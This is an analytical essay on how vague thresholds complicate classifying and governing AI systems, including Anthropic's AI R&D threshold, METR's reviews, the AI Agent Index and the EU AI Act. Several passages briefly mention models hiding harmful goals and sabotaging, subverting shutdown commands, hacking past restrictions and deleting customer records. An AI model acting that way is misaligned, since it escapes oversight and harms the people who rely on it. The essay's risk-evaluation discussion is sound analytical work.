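Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but put it in a "gray zone" where the distance to the threshold was unclear. As a precaution, it still made the case about harmful goals that crossing the threshold would have required. In its *Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic said it did this so that compliance would not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what a model can do. It argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have consistent harmful goals or to be able to hide them, and rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage "very low but not negligible". Treating a doubtful case as if it had crossed a threshold, without asserting that it has, is called precautionary classification.

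### Outside criticism of the survey

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, covers the same model and uses much of the same evidence, including the survey, but its conclusion is more confident. Anthropic considered Opus 4.6 "far from being able to fully automate" research in the relevant fields, and rated the risk from automated research very low. The model was now being compared with large teams of the best researchers instead of one new recruit, and a system that is close to matching the recruit may still be a long way from replacing those teams.

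METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agrees that the risk was very low but finds the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. Most of METR's criticism concerns the survey of Anthropic staff. The lowest answer available for the crucial question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so people who put the chance at 1% or 45% would have ticked the same box. The survey also opened with a statement that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher safety level in or out, and a label above the crucial question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

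Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign that it had put strong pressure on them, but following up this selectively can only lower the number of worrying answers. Even after the follow-up, one of the five never answered the question directly. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. METR also doubted that staff could judge the matter accurately, because its own trials with software developers had shown that people struggle to estimate AI's effect on their work.

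METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion mainly because of other evidence. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating a whole field of research. But METR pointed out that ruling out full automation was not enough. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, progress could speed up enormously even if people still chose the direction. The new threshold covers this case with the words "or otherwise dramatically accelerate". Anthropic's evidence on acceleration was limited. It estimated that progress had been fairly steady for about a year, but said it had low confidence in the estimate.

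### How the verdict changed by November

Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research led by Claude, under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast. According to a report carried by Webull, a trading platform, Anthropic concluded that its models did not meet the threshold, but it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests were becoming saturated.

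The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes CoBench, one of the newer tests, which measures how often a model finds the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had solved. An internal system called Model 2 scored 62.8%, up from 54.8% for the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic thought a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company did not plan to release Model 2.

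Mowshowitz also quotes Anthropic's explanation of the threshold's purpose. Anthropic was most worried about a runaway process in which AI research speeds itself up, producing the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in scale within a year. Doubling the pace of progress would be a "potential early warning" of this, so a model could cross the threshold without being very dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold.

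On the same day, METR published a longer investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, took her colleagues' findings to show that the threshold had already been crossed. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, was more cautious. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI was speeding up research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He promised an analysis of where the company stood against its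 policy.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had told investors in a draft prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and that it was not relying on what it had observed from current models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had published a system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold but called this assessment uncertain. Zinner observes that both statements can be true, because the system card assessed a single model, while the prospectus described where the company expected its research to go.

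A company has good reason to declare a threshold met early. If its safeguards take six months to build and it expects to need them in four, waiting for proof would leave it without them for at least two months. Anthropic also had reason to doubt that it would notice promptly when it reached the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company admitted to investors that it had not always recognised an acceleration promptly and might fail to do so again.

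### Sorting the doubts

The difficulty of measuring AI explains much of the hesitation in Anthropic's statements from February to November, but the record contains all five sources of doubt that can affect the calendar assistant.

| What made classification difficult | Source of doubt | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests meant to rule the threshold out | Missing evidence | Harder tests |
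| Some staff answered the survey with a different threshold in mind | Rival meanings | A more carefully worded question |
| Opus 4.6 did far better on one test with different software around it | Choice of frame | Stating which software counts as part of the system |
| The prospectus concerns future models and the company's progress, and the system card concerns one model | Unclear unit | Naming what the verdict is about |
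| "Fully automate" doesn't say how much human help is too much | Vagueness | A more exact definition |

In the test in the third row, the model had to speed up a small program that does heavy calculations. Its best result was a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard software and a 427-fold speedup with experimental software. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about eight hours to achieve a 200-fold speedup and 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold one. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether to count the experimental software as part of "the model".

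We can check whether any of the doubt is due to vagueness by imagining that all the results are in. Suppose Anthropic lists every task its entry-level researchers did last quarter and gives them all to a model, which completes 97% by itself and needs a hint with the rest. New recruits need hints too, so needing some help can't by itself disqualify the model. Several survey respondents thought Opus 4.6 had enough "raw power" for the job, since it sometimes finished a week's work in less than a day with "some human handholding". Enough handholding would presumably make "fully automate" false, but neither the policy nor the ordinary meaning of the words determines how much is enough.

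The work itself also changes as models take over the easier tasks and a company's entry-level researchers spend more time on what the models can't do. If "the work of an entry-level researcher" means whatever they currently do, a model could improve for years without ever automating it. Defining it as what they did in 2024 means a model might automate it while the company is still hiring.

Anthropic seems to have attributed the difficulty mainly to a lack of knowledge. In the system card, it repeated an earlier warning that parts of the threshold involved "fundamental epistemic uncertainty" or needed better measurement. But it also wrote that there was no "bright line" at which the risks from automated research became concerning. Better measurement would show how far a model has moved toward danger, but it couldn't establish an exact point at which the risks become concerning.

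The lack of a line also creates a practical version of the sorites argument. Each new model is usually only a little more capable than the last, so a company that asks only whether it is much more dangerous than its predecessor can answer no every time. Anthropic warned of this "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of a threshold, when discussing a biology test, and declined to treat the test as strong evidence of safety.

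### Would a better definition be enough?

One could reply that this shows only that Anthropic chose its words badly. If we stipulated an exact cut-off for "agent", we would no longer be talking about the same thing, but a company can define a threshold in its own policy however it likes. Anthropic could have required a model to complete 95% of a fixed list of tasks from 2024, with no more than one hint per task.

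The reply is largely right, and the February revision shows how much a better definition can help. It sets the threshold at "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" in one year, which replaces a changing job with a fixed period and "fully" with a factor of two. METR could compare an estimate with that figure, which it could not have done with "fully automate".

Even so, comparing 1.9 with 2 requires more decisions. The threshold in the August report counts only the acceleration due to AI. If AI is responsible for 60% of the extra progress, it has raised the pace from 1 to 1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.54, well short of double. But METR compared recent progress with the period just before October 2025, when AI may already have been helping. If AI had made progress 10% faster by then, the pace is now 1.9 × 1.1 = 2.09 times what it was before that speedup, which could meet the threshold if AI caused all of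 the acceleration. METR's estimate also relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests, and an index with different tests might give a different figure.

A longer definition could settle the baseline, the index and the method for attributing progress to AI. Most of the remaining doubt would then be about facts, some of which are hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

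But an exact definition can measure the wrong thing. A rule that requires a model to do 95% of a list of tasks would miss one that can do only 80% of them but makes senior researchers ten times as productive. The more precisely a company specifies its threshold, the more likely it is that some dangerous model will fall just outside it. Vague wording such as "dramatically accelerate" at least lets evaluators consider dangers that nobody foresaw.

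### What another test is worth

Whether to run another test depends on which kind of doubt remains. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that a model has crossed a dangerous level of ability. If it has, it will cause 100 units of harm without safeguards. Safeguards would prevent all of that harm but impose a burden equivalent to 20 units.

Going without safeguards costs 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average, so it is better to pay 20 for them. With a perfect test, the company would need safeguards only in the 30% of cases in which the model has crossed the threshold, and its average cost would fall to 0.3 × 20 = 6. The test is therefore worth up to 20 − 6 = 14.

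With these figures, safeguards are worth applying whenever the chance of crossing the threshold is above 0.2. A perfect test saves the most, 16, when the chance is exactly 0.2. At 0.9 it saves only 2, because the company will almost certainly need the safeguards anyway.

Real tests are imperfect. Suppose one catches 90% of models that have crossed the threshold but also raises a false alarm for 20% of those that haven't. With the original chance of 0.3, the company will get an alarm 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41% of the time and pay 20 for safeguards. In another 3% of cases, the test will miss a dangerous model and the company will suffer the full harm of 100. The average cost is 0.41 × 20 + 0.03 × 100 = 11.2, so this test is worth 8.8.

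A completely saturated test provides no evidence about whether a model has crossed the dangerous level, because the model will pass it either way. The calculation also shows that the lowest answer in Anthropic's survey, "less than 50%", was too broad. An employee who chose it might put the chance at 10%, in which case the company should do without the safeguards, or at 40%, in which case it should adopt them. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people give any percentage.

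Suppose the company already knows everything about the model, including how much help it needs, how much it speeds up research and how much harm it would do. The only question left is whether this counts as "fully automating" a researcher's work. The company would learn nothing from another test, because it already knows what the result would be. Epistemicists can agree, since they think the term has a boundary that testing a model could not reveal.

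The harm is already known and is the same whatever anyone calls the model. Safeguards with a burden of 20 are worth having if the harm is 60, but not if it is 10. Someone might still arrive at the number 0.3, perhaps because the model crosses the threshold on three out of ten reasonable ways to make the word more precise, but it would be a mistake to multiply that number by 100 to estimate the harm.

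### Deciding when no fact settles the answer

Anthropic made public commitments in terms of its threshold, so whether it has kept them can depend on how the word is applied, even if the harm doesn't. If it is indeterminate whether a model has crossed the threshold, it can also be indeterminate whether the company has kept those commitments.

J. Robert G. Williams examines choices of this kind in *Decision-Making under Indeterminacy* (2014). He considers cases where there is no fact about which outcome an action will lead to, as opposed to a fact that we don't know. His main example is a person who acts in her own interest when it is indeterminate whether she will survive to enjoy the benefits. Williams argues that she has to settle the question arbitrarily to choose, and that her choice limits how she may choose later.

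His account also counts against some kinds of hedging. Suppose a company would lose 100 in trust if it broke a commitment, and would have to spend 20 on safeguards to keep it. A half-measure costs 10, but if the commitment applied, people would still be somewhat disappointed and the company would lose another 15. The table shows the total loss from each option on two sharpenings of the threshold.

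| | Full safeguards | Half-measure | No safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening on which the model has crossed | 20 | 25 | 100 |
| Sharpening on which it hasn't | 20 | 10 | 0 |

If the company thought the two rows equally likely to be correct, it should choose the half-measure, which costs 17.5 on average, compared with 20 for full safeguards and 50 for none. But the half-measure is not the best option in either row, so if there is no correct row and the company has to adopt one, it should choose full safeguards or none.

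An arbitrary choice is more reasonable when a person is deciding about her own future than when a company profits from one of the answers. Such a company could declare every doubtful model under the threshold and call the choice arbitrary. Requiring consistency limits this only after the first choice. If a company has treated one borderline model as over the threshold, it should do the same with the next one that is at least as capable.

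A stricter policy is to treat the threshold as crossed if a model crosses it under any sharpening. This removes the temptation to pick the convenient answer, and it is close to what Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had also required it to show that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, which rightly put the burden of proof on the company. The objection is that almost any model would cross the threshold under a sufficiently strict sharpening. A spelling checker automates part of a researcher's work. Nobody would call that "fully" automating it, but it is unclear where the reasonable sharpenings end. The stricter policy is also expensive when the required safeguards are expensive. It cost Anthropic fairly little in February, because the company already had the required security and needed only to write a report. At AI R&D-5, the old policy would have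 required security good enough to stop theft by governments. A company that had to pay for that every time a model came near the threshold would have a strong incentive to move the threshold.

Companies could instead scale their safeguards to the degree of ability. Anthropic's figures for the share of research led by Claude would suit this approach. A company might record everything its models do once they lead 5% of its research, and bring in outside reviewers at 25%. In its February policy, Anthropic suggested that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds could trigger less demanding precautions. A company would then not have to tie all its safeguards to one doubtful threshold. However, some safeguards are of little use unless they are complete. Securing half of a company's computers doesn't help much if thieves can copy the model from one of the others. The share of research led by a model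 may also be a poor measure of danger, since leading 26% of research projects could mean doing a quarter of the routine work or making a quarter of the important decisions. Scaling differs from the hedging in Williams's case because a company that adds safeguards when the danger has grown is responding to a fact, and would have reason to do so even if its policy contained no vague words.

A company that redefines a threshold while a doubtful case is pending can change the answer, even if the old wording had stopped being useful, as "fully automate" arguably had. In February, Anthropic went from being unable to say how far Opus 4.6 was from the old threshold to judging it far from the new one. It had other reasons for the revision, and the new threshold was not simply more lenient, since the company declared nine months later that it had been met. Still, Mowshowitz expects companies to adjust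 their thresholds whenever a model crosses one in a way that seems harmless. He thinks they should sometimes keep a commitment that has come to look foolish, because otherwise people can't rely on it. A company could avoid much of this suspicion by applying a new definition only to models it hasn't yet trained, and by reporting for a while how its models do on the old one too.

The remaining option is to assess the risk directly instead of asking whether a model has crossed the threshold. Where a threshold is only a stand-in for danger, evidence about the danger itself is more useful. METR's review of the August report shows that this can work. METR could not say whether the models of mid-July had crossed the early warning threshold, but it still concluded that catastrophic risk from them was low.

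But direct assessment also uses vague terms. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic does not strictly define "very low", "low" and "medium" risk. Direct assessment also gives up the main advantage of a threshold, which is that outsiders can see when a company ought to act. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that a policy built on "strong arguments", which the company can rewrite at any time, depends mainly on trust.

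Thresholds and direct assessment work better together. A threshold can determine when an assessment has to take place and who carries it out, while the assessment determines the choice of safeguards. The February policy does a little of this. If a risk report covers a model over the threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version, at least one outside organisation must review a fuller version and publish its opinion. A company that also applied such a rule to borderline models would sometimes pay for an unnecessary review, but that is a much smaller mistake than building the wrong safeguards. The review would still be only as informative as the company allowed. METR saw the evidence on acceleration at Anthropic, but readers of its November report have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

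## The AI Agent Index and the EU AI Act, and lines drawn by rule

Anthropic wrote its threshold for its own models. People who catalogue or regulate AI have to sort systems that others built, and they often write a rule that classifies even doubtful cases.

The AI Agent Index is a public catalogue of AI products that can act for their users. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, considered 95 candidates for the latest edition, which covers products available at the end of 2025, and kept 30. They did not try to decide which definition of "agent" is correct. Instead, a product had to meet four criteria that they drew from earlier work:

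- Autonomy: it can work with little oversight and make consequential decisions without constant input from the user.
- Goal complexity: it can break a high-level objective into steps. In practice, it must reliably make at least three tool calls by itself (a tool call is one use of an outside program, such as a web search).
- Environmental interaction: it can change things directly, which in practice means that it can write to a computer and choose its tools.
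- Generality: it can handle under-specified instructions and adapt to new tasks.

It also needed some sign of importance, such as a developer worth at least $1 billion, and the public had to be able to use it for general purposes without programming skills.

The calendar assistant only just meets the second criterion. It makes three tool calls: one to read the calendar, one to look up the barber's opening hours and one to enter the appointment. An assistant that received the calendar with the request would need only two calls for the same job. If it could not make more than two, it would not qualify for the Index.

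The AI Agent Index includes Claude Code but excludes GitHub Copilot. Anthropic advertises Claude Code as a coding agent, but Staufer and colleagues include it because it can do general-purpose tasks by writing and running code. They exclude Copilot because they consider it a narrow, coding-only agent, not because it lacks agency, so the Index should not be read as a list of everything that counts as an AI agent. Even the difference in breadth is debatable, since Copilot's agent mode can also run terminal commands.

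The number 30 also depends on how one counts. When a company sold both ready-made agents and a tool for building similar ones, Staufer and colleagues usually combined them into one entry. The previous edition documented 67 agents. The new one has fewer, even though interest in agents had grown enormously, because the team rewrote the criteria to study fewer systems in more depth. The drop is therefore not evidence that fewer agents existed.

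### What a stipulated line does

In most countries, people can vote from the age of 18, although they don't suddenly gain good political judgment on that birthday. Austrians can vote at 16 and Italians at 18, but this doesn't mean that Austrians mature two years earlier. A voting age lets officials decide who may vote without finding a boundary between mature and immature people.

A voting age doesn't redefine maturity in the way an exact cut-off for "agent" would redefine agency, because nobody offers it as a definition. A voting age of 4 or 40 would still be a bad line, because it would misclassify people who are clearly immature or clearly mature. Between the clear cases, many lines are defensible, and everyone using the same one may matter more than exactly where it is. The requirement of three tool calls is one such line. Two or four would have worked nearly as well, but a fixed number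 lets different people classify the same products in the same way.

The rule's most obvious drawback is that it treats nearly identical systems differently. The two calendar assistants make the same entry for the same haircut, but only one qualifies. The difference matters a great deal if only one of them needs a licence, though it hardly matters in a catalogue.

A line also gives people a reason to stay just below it. In France, where many labour rules apply from 50 employees, unusually many firms have 49. A developer who wanted to avoid a three-call rule could combine the calendar search, the check of the barber's opening hours and the booking into a single tool. The assistant would then make one call, and the user would notice no difference. If a law covered systems that run for eight hours without approval, a developer could require somebody to press a button after seven and a half hours.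 Some such changes would make systems safer, because a person who has to press a button might look at the screen first, but combining three tools into one probably wouldn't.

The words around the number are also imprecise. Staufer and colleagues require a product to make three calls "reliably", and it is unclear whether succeeding 80% of the time is enough. They could require 95% success on a fixed set of tasks, but they would also have to define "consequential" decisions and "substantial" changes to the environment. Lawmakers have the same difficulty. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises a US Senate bill of 2025 under which officials would assess, among other things, systems that can operate autonomously "for long periods". In the coding series, systems stopped for approval after anything from one minute to eight hours, and it is unclear which of these periods would count as long.

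Staufer and colleagues documented doubtful candidates in full before deciding whether to include them, and they accept corrections through a public form. That is reasonable for a catalogue, where the worst result of a mistake is a missing entry. But a developer deciding whether to release a product needs to know beforehand how it will be classified.

### The EU's definition of an AI system

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to AI systems, which Article 3 defines as machine-based systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". These systems may or may not adapt after deployment, but they must infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

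"Varying levels" sets almost no minimum for autonomy. Under guidelines the European Commission published in February 2025, a system is autonomous enough if a person supplies the input and the system generates the output by itself. The parking-fine chatbot easily meets this condition. The requirement that a system infer how to produce its output excludes many more systems.

The guidelines use that requirement to exclude several kinds of simple software. These include basic data processing, such as sorting a database or using an ordinary spreadsheet, and simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. The Commission also excludes programs that rely on classical heuristics, such as a traditional chess program that searches through possible moves and judges positions by rules its programmers wrote.

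The chess program shows how little this definition has to do with agency. It has a goal, looks several moves ahead and responds to what its opponent does. A spam filter trained on old emails does none of this, yet only the filter is an AI system under the Act. Lawmakers may still have good reasons to worry more about software that learned its rules from data than about software whose rules somebody wrote.

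The exclusion for simple prediction also has borderline cases. Suppose a forecaster starts with last week's average, then gives recent days more weight, then adds air pressure, then wind, and finally replaces the formula with a neural network. The first program is outside the definition and the last is inside, but it is hard to say which change brings it inside. The Commission accepts that no list could settle every case and that someone has to examine each system. Its guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the definition means.

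Neither the Act nor these guidelines define an AI agent. Official descriptions exist elsewhere. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on the security of AI agent systems, which it described as capable of planning and taking autonomous actions that affect the real world. This was a working description to clarify what people should comment on, and it created no legal duties.

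Since 2000, American law has defined an "electronic agent" as, roughly, a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing it at the time. Even software that automatically confirms orders for an online shop may qualify. The definition exists so that a contract doesn't fail merely because a program helped to make it, and the threshold should be low for that purpose. But the shop shouldn't have to undergo a safety evaluation just because its software meets this definition.

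The AI Act does draw one precise line, presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the line as posing a systemic risk after considering, among other things, its level of autonomy and the tools it can use. This discretion reduces the incentive to keep training compute just below the line, but it also makes developers less certain how their models will be classified.

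### A ban on "precursor" traits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter proposal in September 2026, which has not become law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, describes a permanent ban on systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The ban would also cover systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

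The bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" characteristics, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article by Del Schlangen. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers.

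Schlangen objects that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. The sponsors said when they announced it that today's models can hack into computers in this way and automate research to build smarter AI. Schlangen allows that people could debate whether doubling the pace of research counts as "greatly" accelerating it, but thinks "automate" isn't open to that debate because no adverb qualifies it.

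The objection is strong as a criticism of the sponsors, who can hardly describe present models in the words of their own ban and then deny that it covers them. But "automate" is less clear than Schlangen suggests. A program that schedules experiments automates part of AI research. If automating any part is enough, the bill bans a great deal of ordinary software, and if a system must automate the whole process, the bill may not ban any present model. Without "fully", the bill's wording allows even more readings than Anthropic's "fully automate", which is already vague.

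The sponsors could reply that they mean to cover present systems, since they also want to pause advanced AI development. But the pause would end once a new federal agency had rules in place, while the ban would continue. Sanders and Casar also expect the agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands, which suggests that a system could become legal again once its developer had removed them. That would be difficult with the first trait on the list, because a model that is good at speeding up AI research is probably just good at programming and running experiments.

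The bill's wording is very close to Anthropic's own threshold, but under Anthropic's policy a model in the gray zone only leads to a longer report. Under the bill, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A developer who suspects that a model might be covered and goes ahead anyway could be acting recklessly. Cautious companies would therefore treat every borderline system as banned, whether or not Congress intended this. US courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids.

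Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Such a bill could cover fewer current systems, but it would have to define recursive self-improvement. According to Reason, the existing bill uses the term once and does not define it.

### Profiles with levels

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose that regulators describe a system along four dimensions instead of asking only whether it is an agent. Like Dung, they produce an agency profile, but theirs uses fixed levels from 0 to 5. Three of the dimensions work as follows.

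| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | No goal | Can't perform a task in any domain |
| 1 | Does one task automatically | Pursues one goal fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does several, with a person ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence | Closely related tasks |
| 3 | Does most tasks, with input on critical decisions | Divides a goal into subgoals | Several different domains |
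| 4 | Does all tasks in certain circumstances | Balances and orders many subgoals | Most domains of human thinking |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Also generates its own goals and interprets vague ones | All human cognitive tasks |

The fourth dimension, efficacy, combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters. Suppose we give constrained, intermediate and comprehensive impact the values 1, 2 and 3, and do the same for simulated environments, environments that the system affects only through people, and physical ones. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels then follow a simple formula:

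efficacy = impact + environment − 1

A system with intermediate impact in a physical environment scores 2 + 3 − 1 = 4, while a system that can only observe scores 0 in any environment.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply the scales to four systems, all of which are now fairly old.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
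| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| A Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Even these scores involve some judgment. AlphaGo has complete mastery of a simulated board, so one could call its impact comprehensive and give it an efficacy of 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it 1, partly because it can't change the rules of the game. But a Waymo car can't change the laws of physics either, so it's unclear how much this limit should count.

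Bent grades only systems that meet her minimum requirements. She uses "agenticness" for the degree to which a system has the features of an agent, and avoids "agency" because of its philosophical associations. Her dimensions include learning and coherence over time, which have no separate scale in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, but they leave out generality. Each dimension has a threshold, an intermediate and an advanced level. On interaction with the environment, for example, a factory robot that picks up specified parts is at the threshold, while a system that combines tools in new ways to solve unfamiliar problems is much higher.

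Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme gives ChatGPT-3.5 a full profile, with an efficacy of 2 because it can influence the world through the people who read its answers. But Bent's minimum excludes basic chatbots, so the parking-fine chatbot would get no grade. Her main complaint about how people use the word "agent" is that it covers almost everything, and the minimum prevents this. However, a regulator who looked only at agents would have no description of a system just below the minimum, even a very persuasive one. Regulators could avoid this by grading every system and using the minimum only to decide which ones to call agents.

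### A profile of Claude Code

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't rate Claude Code, but Staufer and colleagues describe it in enough detail for a rough rating. Claude Code can read and edit files, run commands and keep notes in text files as memory. By default, it needs the user's approval to run commands or edit files. In plan mode it is much like a simple chatbot, while with automatic approval it can take many steps with different tools before it needs the user again.

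| Dimension | Plausible level | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2 to 4, depending on the settings | Which decisions are "critical" |
| Efficacy | 3 or 4 | Whether a computer's files belong to a physical environment |
| Goal complexity | 4, and part of 5 | What to do with a system that meets half of a level |
| Generality | 3 or 4 | How to count domains of human thinking |

The profile keeps each system's scores separate, so the dimensions don't have to be weighted, which was the difficulty with the night updater and the careful assistant. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also connect the dimensions to different safeguards. More autonomy calls for closer monitoring and a way to override the system, while more complex goals call for better ways to check whether it is doing what people want. A regulator could therefore monitor the updater closely and examine the assistant's plans without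 deciding which of them is an agent.

The weights matter again if the law attaches a single consequence to the whole profile. Suppose the law requires a licence for any system that reaches level 4 on at least two dimensions. Then the Waymo car needs a licence and Claude 3.5 Sonnet doesn't. If the law instead requires one for any system whose four scores total at least 13, both need a licence, since the car scores 14 and Claude scores 13.

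Some of the doubts in the last column come from gaps in the scales. If Claude Code deletes a company's customer records, it acts neither through a person nor on a tangible object in the ordinary sense. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel could fix this by adding a category for digital environments that people rely on. Similarly, level 5 of goal complexity combines generating one's own goals with interpreting vague instructions. All 30 products in the Index are expected to interpret vague instructions, but Claude Code mostly works on what its user asks for. Splitting the level in two would solve this.

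The doubts about "critical" decisions and "most" domains are more persistent. Many decisions fall between choosing a variable's name, which isn't critical, and deleting the customer records, which is. Replacing a software component that hundreds of other files use is one example. Deciding whether Claude Code has mastered most domains of human thinking also requires deciding whether law is one domain or twenty. Four scales with six levels each have 20 boundaries, while a yes-or-no classification has only one. But placing a system on the wrong side of one of those 20 usually matters less than getting the yes-or-no classification wrong, provided that the safeguards also increase gradually.

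The range of 2 to 4 for autonomy is a different problem because it reflects users' choices. Two people can run the same version of Claude Code, one approving every edit and the other letting it edit without approval. A rule could apply to the setting each person uses, which regulators would find hard to check, or to the most autonomous setting available. Staufer and colleagues took a similar approach to platforms for building agents, assessing the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up.
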